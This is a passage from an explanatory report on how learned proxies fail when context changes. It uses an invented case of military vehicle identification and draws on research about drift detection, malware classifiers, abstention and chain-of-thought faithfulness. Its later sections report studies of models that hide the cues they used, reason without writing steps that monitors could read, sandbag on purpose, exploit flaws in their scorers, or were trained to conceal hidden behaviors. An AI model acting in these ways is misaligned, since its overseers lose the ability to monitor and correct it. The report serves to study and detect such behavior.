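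*Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a later version of the study, reports that the performance of robust methods varied greatly with the type of shift and was no better than that of ordinary methods. The choice of model and its settings mattered more than how wide a range of shifts a method was designed to guard against. This is to be expected if the tables leave out the context, because a different training method can't supply it.

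The 80% figure describes five chosen datasets, so it doesn't estimate how often deployed models face concept shift. It is probably more relevant to judging hostility, which depends on something the image doesn't show, than to ordinary image recognition.

### What a test of context-broken proxies would need

A benchmark for this failure would include the same input more than once, with different correct answers in different contexts. A photograph of a T-72 could appear once with a report that only the enemy operates T-72s in the sector, and again with a report that a Czech unit operates them there. The benchmark would also need to include the photograph with no report, because much existing software would receive it that way.

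A benchmark should include some contexts in which the proxy remains useful. In Colored MNIST's test environment, a model that ignores color can be right at most 75% of the time, while one that adjusted for the reversed link between color and label could be right 90% of the time. Researchers usually treat 75% as the ideal, so the benchmark favors ignoring color over learning its new relationship to the label. Ghosal and colleagues' version of Waterbirds comes closer to meeting the requirement, because some of its birds are too blurred to recognize without the background.

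Worst-group accuracy would be a poor score for such a test, because using it assumes that the input determines the label. In the army log, with groups defined by sector and label, the most accurate rule for a model given the sector has a worst-group accuracy of 0%, since it misses every hostile vehicle in the mixed sector, while a coin toss scores 50%. Scoring the predicted probabilities by mean squared error ranks the two more sensibly, with an error of 0.031 for the model given the sector and 0.25 for the coin toss.

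Some contexts should appear only in the final test, because engineers who choose settings using examples from a coalition sector already know that the sector exists. The test would also need enough cases in each context. Estimating an accuracy near 40% to within five points, with 95% confidence, takes about 370 independent cases.

Someone would have to verify the labels without using the proxy, to avoid repeating the soldiers' mistake. That may be the most expensive part, but military exercises could help, because their organizers know which side every vehicle is on. Salaudeen and colleagues suggest looking for natural interventions, which are events such as a pandemic that change the correlations in data without researchers' involvement. The arrival of an allied battalion with T-72s is another such event, and the organizers of an exercise would record the date and the unit.

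## Whether a failed proxy can be detected without new labels

In a war, the people running a model might not hear that an ally had moved in with T-72s, and would need another way to tell that the proxy had stopped working. Verifying vehicles takes time, so ideally they could tell from the unlabeled images the model already receives.

### Identical images from different sectors

Suppose that the ordinary and mixed sectors of the invented army log, where 98% and 40% of the vehicles are hostile, produce the same images with the same frequency. A detector receives a batch of *m* images and raises an alarm with probability D(x₁, …, x_m), which can depend on anything in those images. Its alarm rate in a sector is the average of D over the batches that the sector produces. Because the batches have the same distribution in both,

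P(alarm | mixed) = E[D(X₁, …, X_m)] = P(alarm | ordinary).

A detector that raises a false alarm in 1% of ordinary sectors therefore detects only 1% of mixed ones. More images or a larger network wouldn't help. Real sectors would differ at least slightly, so the detection rate could exceed the false alarm rate, but by no more than the *total variation distance* between the two distributions of batches. This is the largest difference between an event's probabilities under the two distributions.

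Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues proved a more general result in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022). Even someone who knew the full distribution of the training data and of the new inputs could not, in general, work out a model's accuracy on the new data without a further assumption that determines the new P(Y|X). *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) similarly concludes that, in training, labeled data from one setting and unlabeled data from another are generally not enough to identify the features that work in both.

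Two common assumptions make the accuracy calculable. Under covariate shift, an analyst can reweight the old errors to match the new mix of inputs. Under *label shift*, the mix of labels changes but each class looks the same as before. An analyst can then estimate the new mix from the new inputs, as long as the classes look different from each other.

The two assumptions can give different answers for the same images. Suppose an army trains a model in a place where 60 of every 100 vehicles have a Soviet pattern and 45 of those 60 are hostile. The other 40 have a Western pattern, and 5 of them are hostile. A model that labels only the Soviet-pattern vehicles hostile is right 80% of the time. Later, 84% of the vehicles on camera have a Soviet pattern.

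| What might have happened | Accuracy of judging by pattern |
|---|---|
| Covariate shift: each pattern indicates hostility as often as before | 77% |
| Label shift: more vehicles are hostile, but each side has the same mix of patterns as before | 88% |
| An ally brought in 150 Soviet-pattern vehicles for every 100 vehicles already there | 32% |

An alarm about the rise from 60% to 84% would be correct in all three cases, but the army couldn't tell from the images whether its model had improved or become worse than a coin toss.

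Even if we assume label shift, we couldn't detect the failure without new labels in the original log, where every vehicle has a Soviet pattern. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) uses a classifier's predictions to detect a change in the mix of labels, but here the predictions would stay the same because friendly and hostile T-72s look alike.

*On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017) proposes a method for tracking changes in P(Y|X) indirectly, without labels. The method takes the classifier into account, so it can ignore input changes that don't matter for classification. This improves on detectors that react to any input change, but the method can respond to a change in the labels only if the inputs change too.

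### Low confidence

A model that becomes less sure of its answers may be making more mistakes. Garg and colleagues based a method called Average Thresholded Confidence on this idea. It sets a confidence threshold so that the share of labeled validation examples below it equals the model's error rate on those examples. The share of new examples below the same threshold then estimates the new error rate. Across a range of image and text datasets, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

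If a model is 90% accurate in validation and a new camera leaves 30% of its predictions below the confidence threshold, the method estimates 70% accuracy. But if a partner nation brings in T-72s and the images stay the same, neither the model's confidence nor the estimate changes. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their own proof implies the method must fail on some kinds of shift.

Low confidence is also a poor guide to which cases people should check. Ghosal and colleagues found that methods for collecting more data where a model is uncertain worked poorly when there were several hidden contexts. They suspect that a model estimates its uncertainty poorly when it can't identify the context. A model trained on ordinary sectors would be about 98% confident that a Czech T-72 was hostile, so a system that referred only low-confidence cases to a person would not refer that one.

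### Out-of-distribution detection

An out-of-distribution detector flags inputs that don't resemble the training data. In *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection*, Ming, Yin and Li (2021) tested how such detectors perform when a model relies on a spurious feature. They trained networks on versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird in 50%, 70% or 90% of images. They tested the networks on landscapes with no bird and photographs of house numbers, both of which a detector should reject. They set the detector's threshold to accept 95% of ordinary bird images.

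| Background matches bird | Landscapes without birds accepted | House numbers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no correlation) | 59.9% | 15.3% |
| 70% | 74.2% | 25.5% |
| 90% | 74.4% | 43.9% |

The stronger correlation made detection worse, though the size of the effect is uncertain because there were only four runs and their results varied widely. The detector also accepted most of the landscapes when there was no correlation, so the spurious feature wasn't the only cause. On average, the networks classified 93.9% of the empty water scenes as waterbirds.

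Detectors that used a network's internal features were much better at rejecting unrelated images. At the 70% setting, one of them, the Mahalanobis score, accepted 0.8% of these images, compared with 47.5% for a detector based on confidence. But it still accepted 69.4% of the empty landscapes, compared with 74.7% for the confidence-based detector.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that better confidence and feature-distance scores can't solve this problem, because neither measures whether an input came from a different distribution. Confidence measures how sure a model is about which of its known labels to choose, and feature distance measures how unusual the input's values are inside the network. In one experiment, they trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether the Mahalanobis score, a feature-distance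 score, could separate these from dogs. The AUC was 0.537, barely better than guessing, because the network had never needed to distinguish dogs from cats.

Li and colleagues also trained a classifier on the internal features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, an advantage no real detector would have. It still couldn't clearly separate the two on the harder sets, so some of the necessary information was missing from the features. Larger models, ensembles and training on examples of unfamiliar images did not fix the underlying mismatch.

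A dog looks different from a cat, so a network with the right features could detect the dog. A friendly T-72 may look exactly like an enemy one, and a detector that flags neither is working correctly. If the Czech tanks had a turret that didn't appear in the training images, a detector might flag them, but it would also flag enemy tanks with a new turret.

### Disagreement between models

Two models that use different features may agree in training and disagree once one of the features stops working. Suppose the army compares its origin rule with the software that reads vehicle markings, which identifies a vehicle's side correctly 85% of the time. The origin rule calls every vehicle hostile, so the two disagree whenever the software reads a vehicle as friendly or neutral. If *h* is the share of vehicles that are hostile, this happens at the rate

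0.15*h* + 0.85(1 − *h*) = 0.85 − 0.70*h*.

The disagreement rate is 16.4% in an ordinary sector and 57% in the mixed one. In a batch of 50 vehicles, the army would see about 8 disagreements in the first and 28 or 29 in the second, so it could detect the change without verifying any vehicles. It could also solve for *h* and estimate that 40% of the vehicles were hostile.

This is compatible with the proof because the images do change, with more of them showing friendly markings. The estimate also depends on the software staying 85% accurate. If mud covered the markings and made the software no better than chance, the software and the rule would disagree about half the time in an ordinary sector, and the army might stop using a rule that was still right 98% of the time. Disagreement would also rise if the enemy copied the friendly markings, so the rate alone doesn't show which model is wrong.

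Recent methods look for disagreement without requiring anyone to choose the second feature. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) introduced one called D3M. It uses a network whose last layer produces a range of plausible scores for each class instead of a single score. D3M samples from that range to get many alternative sets of predictions for a batch, then records the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the network's main predictions. Repeating this on familiar data establishes how much disagreement is normal. Once the network is in use, D3M raises an alarm if the disagreement on a new batch is unusually high.

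The table gives the share of harmful changes that D3M and two other methods detected. Detectron also measures disagreement, but it needs the training data and further training while the model is in use. Relative Mahalanobis measures the distance between internal features.

| Change, and number of new inputs | D3M | Detectron | Relative Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease patients at other hospitals, 10 | 38% | 24% | 11% |
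| Heart disease patients at other hospitals, 50 | 69% | 82% | 66% |
| A re-collected set of small photographs, 10 | 40% | 37% | 5% |
| A re-collected set of small photographs, 50 | 74% | 83% | 4% |
| Tissue images from another hospital, 10 | 89% | 97% | 16% |
| Tissue images from another hospital, 50 | 99% | 96% | 89% |

On the photographs, Relative Mahalanobis did no better than random alarms at the 10% false alarm rate the researchers had set. Disagreement did much better. D3M's results on heart disease varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 points for batches of 50. D3M raised few false alarms on hospital records from later years, when the model's accuracy had barely changed.

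These results are useful to a hospital with a new scanner, but the proof that disagreement indicates lower accuracy assumes that the correct label for each input stays the same, which excludes concept shift. D3M also draws its alternatives only from the last layer, and Nguyen and colleagues note that this limits how varied the alternatives are. If all of them treat a T-72 as hostile, they will keep agreeing after the ally arrives.

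### Five verified vehicles

A few labels are enough to detect a large change. Suppose the army picks five Soviet-pattern vehicles at random in a sector, finds out whose they are, and raises an alarm if at least two are friendly or neutral. If a share *h* of the vehicles there are hostile,

P(alarm) = 1 − *h*⁵ − 5*h*⁴(1 − *h*).

This rule gives a false alarm rate of about 0.4% in an ordinary sector, where *h* is 0.98, and a detection rate of about 91% in the mixed sector, where *h* is 0.40. The table compares it with two other rules and adds a milder change, in which 90% of the vehicles are still hostile.

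| Alarm if | 98% hostile (false alarm) | 40% hostile | 90% hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 5 is not hostile | 9.6% | 99% | 41% |
| At least 2 of 5 are not hostile | 0.4% | 91% | 8% |
| At least 3 of 10 are not hostile | 0.1% | 99% | 7% |

A handful of checks would usually miss the milder change, even though the rule's error rate would be five times as high as before.

The calculation also assumes that the checks are independent and come from the sector in question. Five tanks from one convoy probably belong to the same army, so checking all five adds little to checking one. If the army picked its five vehicles at random from the whole log, where the mixed sector has 5% of the sightings, there would be a 77% chance that none came from that sector. As in a benchmark, the checks can't rely on the design, so they would need something like radio contact or a list of friendly units.

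The army also cannot check only the vehicles that its model classifies with low confidence. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) studies how to combine a cheap, imperfect labeler with a limited number of true labels. Its guarantees require every real failure to have some chance of being audited. Otherwise, the labeler could consistently miss one kind of failure and the audits would never reveal it.

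When audits meet this condition, a cheap labeler can greatly reduce the number of true labels needed. In one experiment, using audits to correct the cheap labeler's estimates took 896 true labels on average, compared with 3,045 when every label was a true one, although it required examining more cases in total. Requesting true labels according to an uncertainty score took 3,297.

### Monitoring the error rate

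Most methods for detecting concept drift track a deployed model's performance and raise an alarm when it worsens, according to *STUDD* (2021). Repeating a fixed test is a poor way to do this because false alarms accumulate. If the army ran the two-of-five test every day in an ordinary sector, it would have about a 75% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

A *sequential test* allows for repeated checking. One version keeps a running score that starts at 1. After each verified vehicle, it multiplies the score by the probability of that result if 40% of the vehicles are hostile, divided by its probability if 98% are. A hostile vehicle multiplies the score by 0.40/0.98, or about 0.41, and any other vehicle multiplies it by 0.60/0.02, or 30. In an ordinary sector, the average multiplier is

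0.98 × (0.40/0.98) + 0.02 × (0.60/0.02) = 1,

so the score has no tendency to grow on average. A theorem called Ville's inequality then limits the chance that it *ever* reaches 100 to 1%, however long the army keeps checking. If the sector is mixed from the start, the score reaches 100 within five checks 82% of the time and within ten checks 98% of the time.

This version is slow if the ally arrives late. After 100 checks in an ordinary sector, 98 of them hostile, the score would be so close to zero that the test would need about 50 more checks to detect the change. The usual remedy is to reset the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1. The test then reacts quickly whenever the ally arrives, but it will eventually raise a false alarm, so the army can only choose a threshold that makes false alarms rare.

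Aleksandr Podkopaev and Aaditya Ramdas developed a sequential test for harmful changes in a deployed model. As Nguyen and colleagues point out, the test needs the true labels, either immediately or after a delay. If 200 new sightings came in from the mixed sector before the first label was verified, the origin rule would already have misclassified about 120 friendly or neutral vehicles.

*Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) describes a test that combines a stream of labeled examples with predictions for unlabeled ones, to get more information from each label. In simulations of a concept shift that left the inputs unchanged, this made the test considerably more likely to detect the shift. The unlabeled examples could help only because the labeled ones had already provided some evidence about the change.

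*Request-and-Reverify* (2018) uses a two-stage test that requests labels only when the first stage detects a possible change. The test did better than a standard error-rate monitor while using far fewer labels. But the first stage relies on signs such as the model's uncertainty, so an allied T-72 that looked like the enemy's might never trigger a request.

In *On the Hardness and Necessity of Supervised Concept Drift Detection*, Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2023) found that many leading label-based monitors missed real changes or raised too many false alarms. They recommend adding unsupervised detectors. Together, the two kinds of monitor would cover both a new camera and a new ally, but only if the army keeps verifying vehicles even when the unsupervised detector finds nothing.

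### Packed software as a sign of malice

Antivirus companies face this problem with opponents who look for their mistakes. A *packer* compresses or encrypts a program, which unpacks itself when it runs. Malware authors use packers to hide code from scanners, but legitimate companies also use them to protect their software from copying. Packing is therefore only a proxy for malice, as a Soviet design is for hostility.

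Packing may be a weak proxy for malice. In *When Malware is Packin' Heat*, Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues (2020) found packing in 75% of the malicious files from a security company's customers and up to 50% of the harmless ones. They also cite a study of 3 million downloads in which the figures were 58% and 54%. If half the files in a collection were malicious, learning that a file was packed would raise the probability that it was malicious from 50% to 60% with the first pair of figures, and to 52% with the second.

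Aghakhani and colleagues trained a classifier on packed malware and unpacked harmless programs, using only features that a scanner can extract without running the file. It wrongly flagged 2.6% of new unpacked harmless programs but 23.4% of packed ones. In another experiment, they used one set of packers for the harmless training files and a different set for the malicious ones, then swapped the two sets for testing. Accuracy was between 0.01% and 12.57%, so the classifier had learned to recognize almost nothing but the packers.

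Commercial products had a similar bias. The researchers took 613 programs from a new installation of Windows 10, packed them with Themida, a packer that legitimate companies use, and submitted them to VirusTotal, which scans files with many antivirus products. More than ten products flagged 564 of the programs as malicious. At least five of the six products that relied on machine learning without running the file flagged 553 of them.

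These mistakes can also get into training data. Researchers often use VirusTotal's results as labels, so a harmless packed program can be labeled as malware in a dataset. A monitor that checked a new classifier's outputs against those labels would count the classifier as correct when it repeated the mistake.

In one test, adding packed harmless programs to the training data reduced the classifier's false alarm rate on such programs from 99.8% to 16.0%. But the classifier often failed on packers that weren't in its training data. When it was trained without files from a packer called kkrunchy, it wrongly flagged 83.1% of the harmless programs packed with kkrunchy.

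Aghakhani and colleagues also made malicious and harmless programs look alike, as if two armies had the same tank. They wrote a packer that encrypted the whole program, so the packed files differed only in their encrypted data. A classifier trained and tested on these files could not tell the malicious programs from the harmless ones. Running a file in an isolated environment provides information that the encrypted file doesn't, but some malware detects such environments and hides its behavior.

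Weakening one proxy can make a malware classifier rely on another, as with the image classifiers that had several shortcuts. In *Beyond the Wrapper*, Mohammed and Zhang (2026) varied the share of harmless training programs that were packed, from none to all. When none were packed, their classifier relied mainly on a byte sequence left by a compiler, which appeared in 3,018 of the 4,396 harmless programs but fewer than 400 of the 4,396 malicious ones. When they added packed harmless programs, the classifier switched to traces of digital certificates, which were more common in harmless files. By their count, at least 85% of the features that mattered most had nothing to do with malicious behavior. That figure depends on an approximate explanation of the classifier and on their judgment of each feature. A certificate may also be reasonable evidence that a program is legitimate, although an attacker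 can try to acquire one.

### Malware detectors over time

Proxies for malice also become outdated as software changes. In *McNdroid*, Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026) collected 858,859 Android apps from 2013 to 2025, trained detectors on apps from 2013 and tested them on later ones. The table shows results for LightGBM, a standard decision-tree method, using features extracted without running the apps. The F1 score combines the share of malware the detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct.

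| Test years | F1 score (out of 100) | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 91.6 | 0.984 |
| 2016–2017 | 40.3 | 0.823 |
| 2018–2025 | 35.7 | 0.840 |

The AUC fell much less than the F1 score, so the detector could still rank malware above harmless apps fairly well. Part of the drop in F1 may therefore come from an outdated decision threshold or a different share of malware in the later data. Scores also varied greatly between years.

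Disagreement between models would have given some warning. Kamol and colleagues trained three classifiers on the 2013 apps, one using the files' contents, one using the apps' behavior when run and one using the structure of their code. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the amount expected by chance. It fell from 0.768 in 2014 to below zero by 2024. Unlike D3M's alternatives, the three classifiers used different information, and Android apps changed visibly over those years.

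A company that monitored only false alarms could miss a decline in its malware scanner's performance. *LAMDA* (2025), an earlier Android benchmark, reports that F1 dropped sharply between 2016 and 2017 while the rate of false alarms stayed low and stable. Users complain when a scanner blocks a harmless app but may not notice malware it misses, so a company that relied on complaints would have had little sign of the problem.

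Retraining with new labels recovered much of the lost performance. Kamol and colleagues tested a method that retrained a detector every month with up to 400 newly labeled apps. The retrained detector's F1 score on apps from 2018 to 2025 was 70.5, about twice that of the LightGBM detector that never received new labels. Another adaptation method scored only 20.6, so the choice of method also mattered.

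Those labels take time and money because experts usually have to provide them. *Trident* (2026) notes that security teams often use out-of-distribution detection techniques to choose which files to label. It also cites evidence that malware developers submit early versions of their programs to public scanning tools. They can keep changing a program until the scanners classify it as an ordinary file. A team that sends only unusual files to its experts may never label that program.

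## Whether models say that a proxy no longer applies

A malware scanner outputs a score, but a language model can also write a warning, for example that it judged a vehicle by its design and that the design means little in this sector. The warning would reach the operator along with the answer, before anyone had verified a vehicle. To give it for the right reason, a model must:

- notice that the context differs from the usual one;
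- know which feature its answer depends on;
- connect the two, by working out that the feature no longer indicates the target category in this context;
- report this, or *abstain*, which means declining to answer or passing the case to someone else.

A model is no more likely to give a justified warning than to succeed at the hardest of these four steps, and it may be far less likely. If it succeeded at each step with probability 0.8, given success at the earlier ones, it would warn in 0.8⁴, or about 41%, of the cases that called for a warning. A model also can't detect a change that isn't reflected in its input.

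### Questions with missing or outdated premises

Abstention tests require a model to notice a problem with a question and report it. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on 20 datasets, with more than 35,000 questions that a model shouldn't answer outright. Some questions leave out a necessary fact, such as one that asks how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 milligrams per kilogram but doesn't state the dog's weight. Others rest on a false premise or have an answer that changed after the model's training.

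The question "Is this T-72 hostile?" has the same flaw as the prednisone question if it comes with a photograph but without the sector, because the answer depends on the sector. If an ally that uses T-72s has just arrived there, the question is more like the outdated questions, because the answer that was right in training is now wrong.

The main measure was the share of such questions on which a model abstained. It ranged from nearly all on one set of questions with no known answer to almost none on a set of medical questions. Size made almost no difference among Llama models with 8 billion to 405 billion parameters. On a dataset that includes outdated questions, models that gave more correct answers tended to abstain less when the answer had changed. A model that has learned the old answers well seems more likely to keep giving them.

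Training models to reason made them worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from, and found that the reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. The drop appeared even in mathematics and science, the subjects that reasoning training emphasizes. When a problem's key facts were removed, the reasoning models often invented them. Letting one of the models reason for longer made it more accurate on complete problems, but its abstention on incomplete ones stayed the same or got worse.

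The models had often detected that something was wrong. Their written reasoning contained more doubt than their final answers, which were still definite. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly concludes that reasoning models internally register whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't. At least part of the failure is therefore in reporting what the model has detected. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the reward used in training causes this. If every training problem has a checkable answer, a guess sometimes earns a reward and abstaining never does.

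Both kinds of model abstained more often, without many needless refusals, when they were given an instruction describing when not to answer. An army could easily add such an instruction to a drone system, but Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that it fixes the underlying weakness. None of the models they tested is current, and they scored the answers with another language model, whose scores were correct for about 88% of a hand-checked sample.

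Artificial Analysis, a firm that evaluates AI models, measures how often newer models guess with a factual recall test called AA-Omniscience. A model's "hallucination rate" is the percentage of the questions it didn't answer correctly where it guessed instead of declining to answer. On the firm's leaderboard, a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, has the lowest rate, 1%, and the next two models have rates of 12% and 13%. The most accurate model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, answered 67% of the questions correctly but isn't among the three with the lowest hallucination rates.

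These rates are only indirect evidence about proxies. They measure whether a model declines to answer when it lacks a fact. A model that calls a Czech T-72 hostile has what it would normally need, an association that was reliable in training, and it may be very confident in that association. A low rate also doesn't prove good judgment, since a program that declined every question would score 0%.

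### Whether models name the feature they used

Researchers often test whether a model can name the feature behind its answer by adding a feature themselves. They ask a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before answering, acknowledges the hint. If it doesn't, the test can't show whether the model was unaware of the hint's effect or knew and didn't report it.

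Chen and colleagues ran this test on two reasoning models in 2025. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports their results. When a hint had changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. When reinforcement learning had increased a model's use of hints, the model mentioned them less than 2% of the time. A proxy can arise in a similar way, since training rewards a model for using the feature but not for mentioning it.

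Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The acknowledgment rate varied with the kind of hint and ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, with no clear relationship to model size.

| Hint | Acknowledged when it changed the answer |
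|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata gives this answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone found this answer through unauthorized access | 79.4% |

The models acknowledged hints that suggested cheating more often than they acknowledged ordinary social pressure. If that pattern extends to other cues, models may also be less likely to acknowledge proxies that look like legitimate reasons, such as a vehicle's design.

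The percentages depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgment rate was 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice what Chen and colleagues found. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment. Scoring the same answers another way raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6% and moved Qwen3.5-27B from seventh place to first.

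An operator who sees only the final answer would learn much less than one who also sees the reasoning. In a rough keyword count, the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and 0%.

Reasoning that doesn't mention a feature is therefore weak evidence that the model didn't use it. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of having used a cue and never acknowledges a cue it didn't use. If its reasoning doesn't mention the cue, the chance that it used the cue is 9% for the model with the highest disclosure rate in Young's test and 38% for the one with the lowest. Chen and Young tested what influenced the models by changing the input and seeing whether the answer changed. An engineer could do the same with a drone model by altering the vehicle's hull in the picture.

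### Cues that nobody planted

Unlike a hint, a vehicle's design is part of the case itself. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) looked for such features in job, loan and university applications. Its program proposes a feature that might matter, writes two versions of each application that differ in that feature, and compares a model's decisions. The paper calls the feature an *unverbalized bias* if it shifts decisions by a statistically significant amount and the model cites it as a reason in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

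They found such biases in all seven models they tested. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when the applicant belonged to a minority religion. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where religion changed the decision. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it rejected the first, citing the applicant's debts, and approved the second on the grounds that good credit outweighed them.

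The models often named the features that mattered. In the hiring task, six of the seven models cited fluency in Spanish too often for it to count as an unverbalized bias. Only QwQ-32B favored Spanish speakers (by 4 points) without usually citing their fluency as a reason. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), which also used no planted hints, reports that reasoning models generally described their reasoning more faithfully than other models, but not always.

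The unmentioned effects in the hiring task were small, at most about 5 points. Models may be more likely to mention a proxy that decides nearly every case. If asked why it called a T-72 hostile, a model might well answer that the tank is a Soviet design that the enemy uses. It would then have named the feature it relied on without recognizing that the Czechs drive the same tank in this sector. When a proxy is this obvious, the difficulty may be in connecting it with the context, which none of these experiments measured.

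### Reasoning without written steps

Written reasoning may also become less informative as models improve. In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body that tests models before their release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that let people monitor models were weakening. In the accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some were weakening faster than they had expected.

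One of these changes is that models can solve harder problems without writing out any steps. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did this with mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was problems that would take the student about 6 minutes. Both times are estimates.

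OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to better pretraining. It predicts that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent, though it describes its measures as imperfect.

Using a simple proxy takes little reasoning, so a model can do it without writing anything down. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) repeated an earlier experiment on eleven models and confirmed that a hint tends to show up in the reasoning when the model has to do a calculation to use it. In *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, Duzan and Cooper Stickland (2026) found that cues nobody pointed out often changed answers without appearing in the reasoning, but appeared more often when using them took several steps.

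A model can get from "T-72" to "hostile" in one step. To conclude that the tank may be friendly, the model has to work out that a brigade has arrived, that the brigade is Czech and that Czech units drive T-72s. An earlier model might have needed to write these steps out. If newer models can do this much reasoning without writing it down, an operator reading the chain of thought may not be able to tell whether the model considered the brigade at all.

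### Training models to describe their own habits

An auditor could ask a model what habits it has, instead of looking for a proxy in its reasoning about a single case. This tests the model's knowledge of its habits separately from any particular decision. Models can sometimes describe habits they acquired in fine-tuning without being trained to describe them. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) call this ability unreliable and tried to train it.

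They began with copies of one model, usually Llama 3.3 70B, and fine-tuned each copy to have a known behavior. Across eight categories they made 682 copies. The category closest to proxies contained simple decision rules, such as always choosing the cheapest home. They then trained an *introspection adapter*, a small set of additional weights that works with every copy. If M is the original model, Δᵢ the change that gives copy *i* its behavior and A the adapter, training minimizes

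−E[log p_{M⊕Δᵢ⊕A}(y | x)] over A,

where ⊕ means adding weights to a model, *x* is a general question about the model's unusual behavior and *y* is a true description of that behavior. A further round of training favored accurate descriptions over invented ones.

The adapter also worked on models trained quite differently. AuditBench is a set of 56 models with hidden behaviors that their developers had trained them not to admit. An AI investigator allowed ten guesses per model identified the behavior 59% of the time with the adapter and 53% of the time with the next-best tool. On smaller models from another family, the share of new behaviors described correctly with the adapter rose from 37.7% at 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% at 14 billion. Without it, the share stayed below 10% at every size. Because even very small adapters helped, Shenoy and colleagues think the models already contain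 the information and that a small change is enough for them to express it.

The introspection adapter's main weakness is false reports. Shenoy and colleagues tested it on two models that sandbagged, meaning they deliberately did badly to hide their abilities. The adapter reported something like sandbagging in 33.0% of its answers about these models, but also in 15.8% of its answers about models with other hidden behaviors. If one model in ten sandbagged, a single such report would raise the probability that a model was sandbagging from 10% to only 19%. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, describe an adapter that needs only the fine-tuned model and its training data. It detected all seven behaviors they implanted and produced about half as many false reports as the introspection adapter.

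These methods are best suited to habits acquired in fine-tuning. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) defines the task as describing how fine-tuning changed a model's weights. A general association between T-72s and Russia probably comes from pretraining, so it would be in the original weights rather than in the change. Shenoy and colleagues found that an adapter can reveal such older habits, but less often. For two behaviors, 22% and 26% of answers described the behavior when fine-tuning added it after the adapter's training, compared with 8% and 10% when the original model already had it.

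A self-report may also list habits without the reason behind them. One test model had learned 52 behaviors that all exploited flaws in the system that scored it. With the adapter, it described 16 of them but never their shared aim. A drone model might similarly report that it labels Soviet-pattern vehicles hostile, without adding that whether that label is right depends on who operates them in the sector. An officer who knew about the Czech battalion could make that connection, so the report would still be useful before deployment.

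### An experiment that would test the warning directly

None of the studies cited here tests whether a model points out that a cue it has learned doesn't apply in the current context. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) comes close by adding a sentence to multiple-choice questions that attributes an answer to a professor, a friend or the user's dog, so the context changes how reliable the same suggestion is. But it measures how often three small models follow the suggestion, and a model could correctly ignore the dog's answer without saying that the source is unreliable.

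A direct test could begin by teaching a model a proxy. Researchers would fine-tune it on short reports of vehicle sightings in which vehicles of one design belong to the enemy 98% of the time. The designs would be invented so that the model couldn't rely on what it already associates with real tanks. The researchers would then swap the designs in some reports, leaving everything else unchanged, to confirm that the model's answers depend on the design.

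Next, they would ask the model to classify new sightings, each with a situation report.

| Situation report | Correct response |
|---|---|
| Only the enemy uses this design here | Use the design, without a warning |
| A partner nation that uses this design has joined the friendly force | Warn that the design no longer shows a vehicle's side |
| A named partner nation has joined, and the model must recall which design it uses | Give the same warning |
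| A partner nation that uses a different design has joined | Use the design, without a warning |

The report that gives only the partner's name would be the hardest, because the model would have to make the connection itself. The partner with a different design is a control to catch models that warn about any change. A suitable score is the warning rate when a warning is due minus the rate when it isn't. A model that warned in 90% of cases where a warning was due and 85% of cases where it wasn't would score 5 points, while one with rates of 60% and 5% would score 55. With 200 independent cases of each kind, the margin of error on the second score would be about 7 points.

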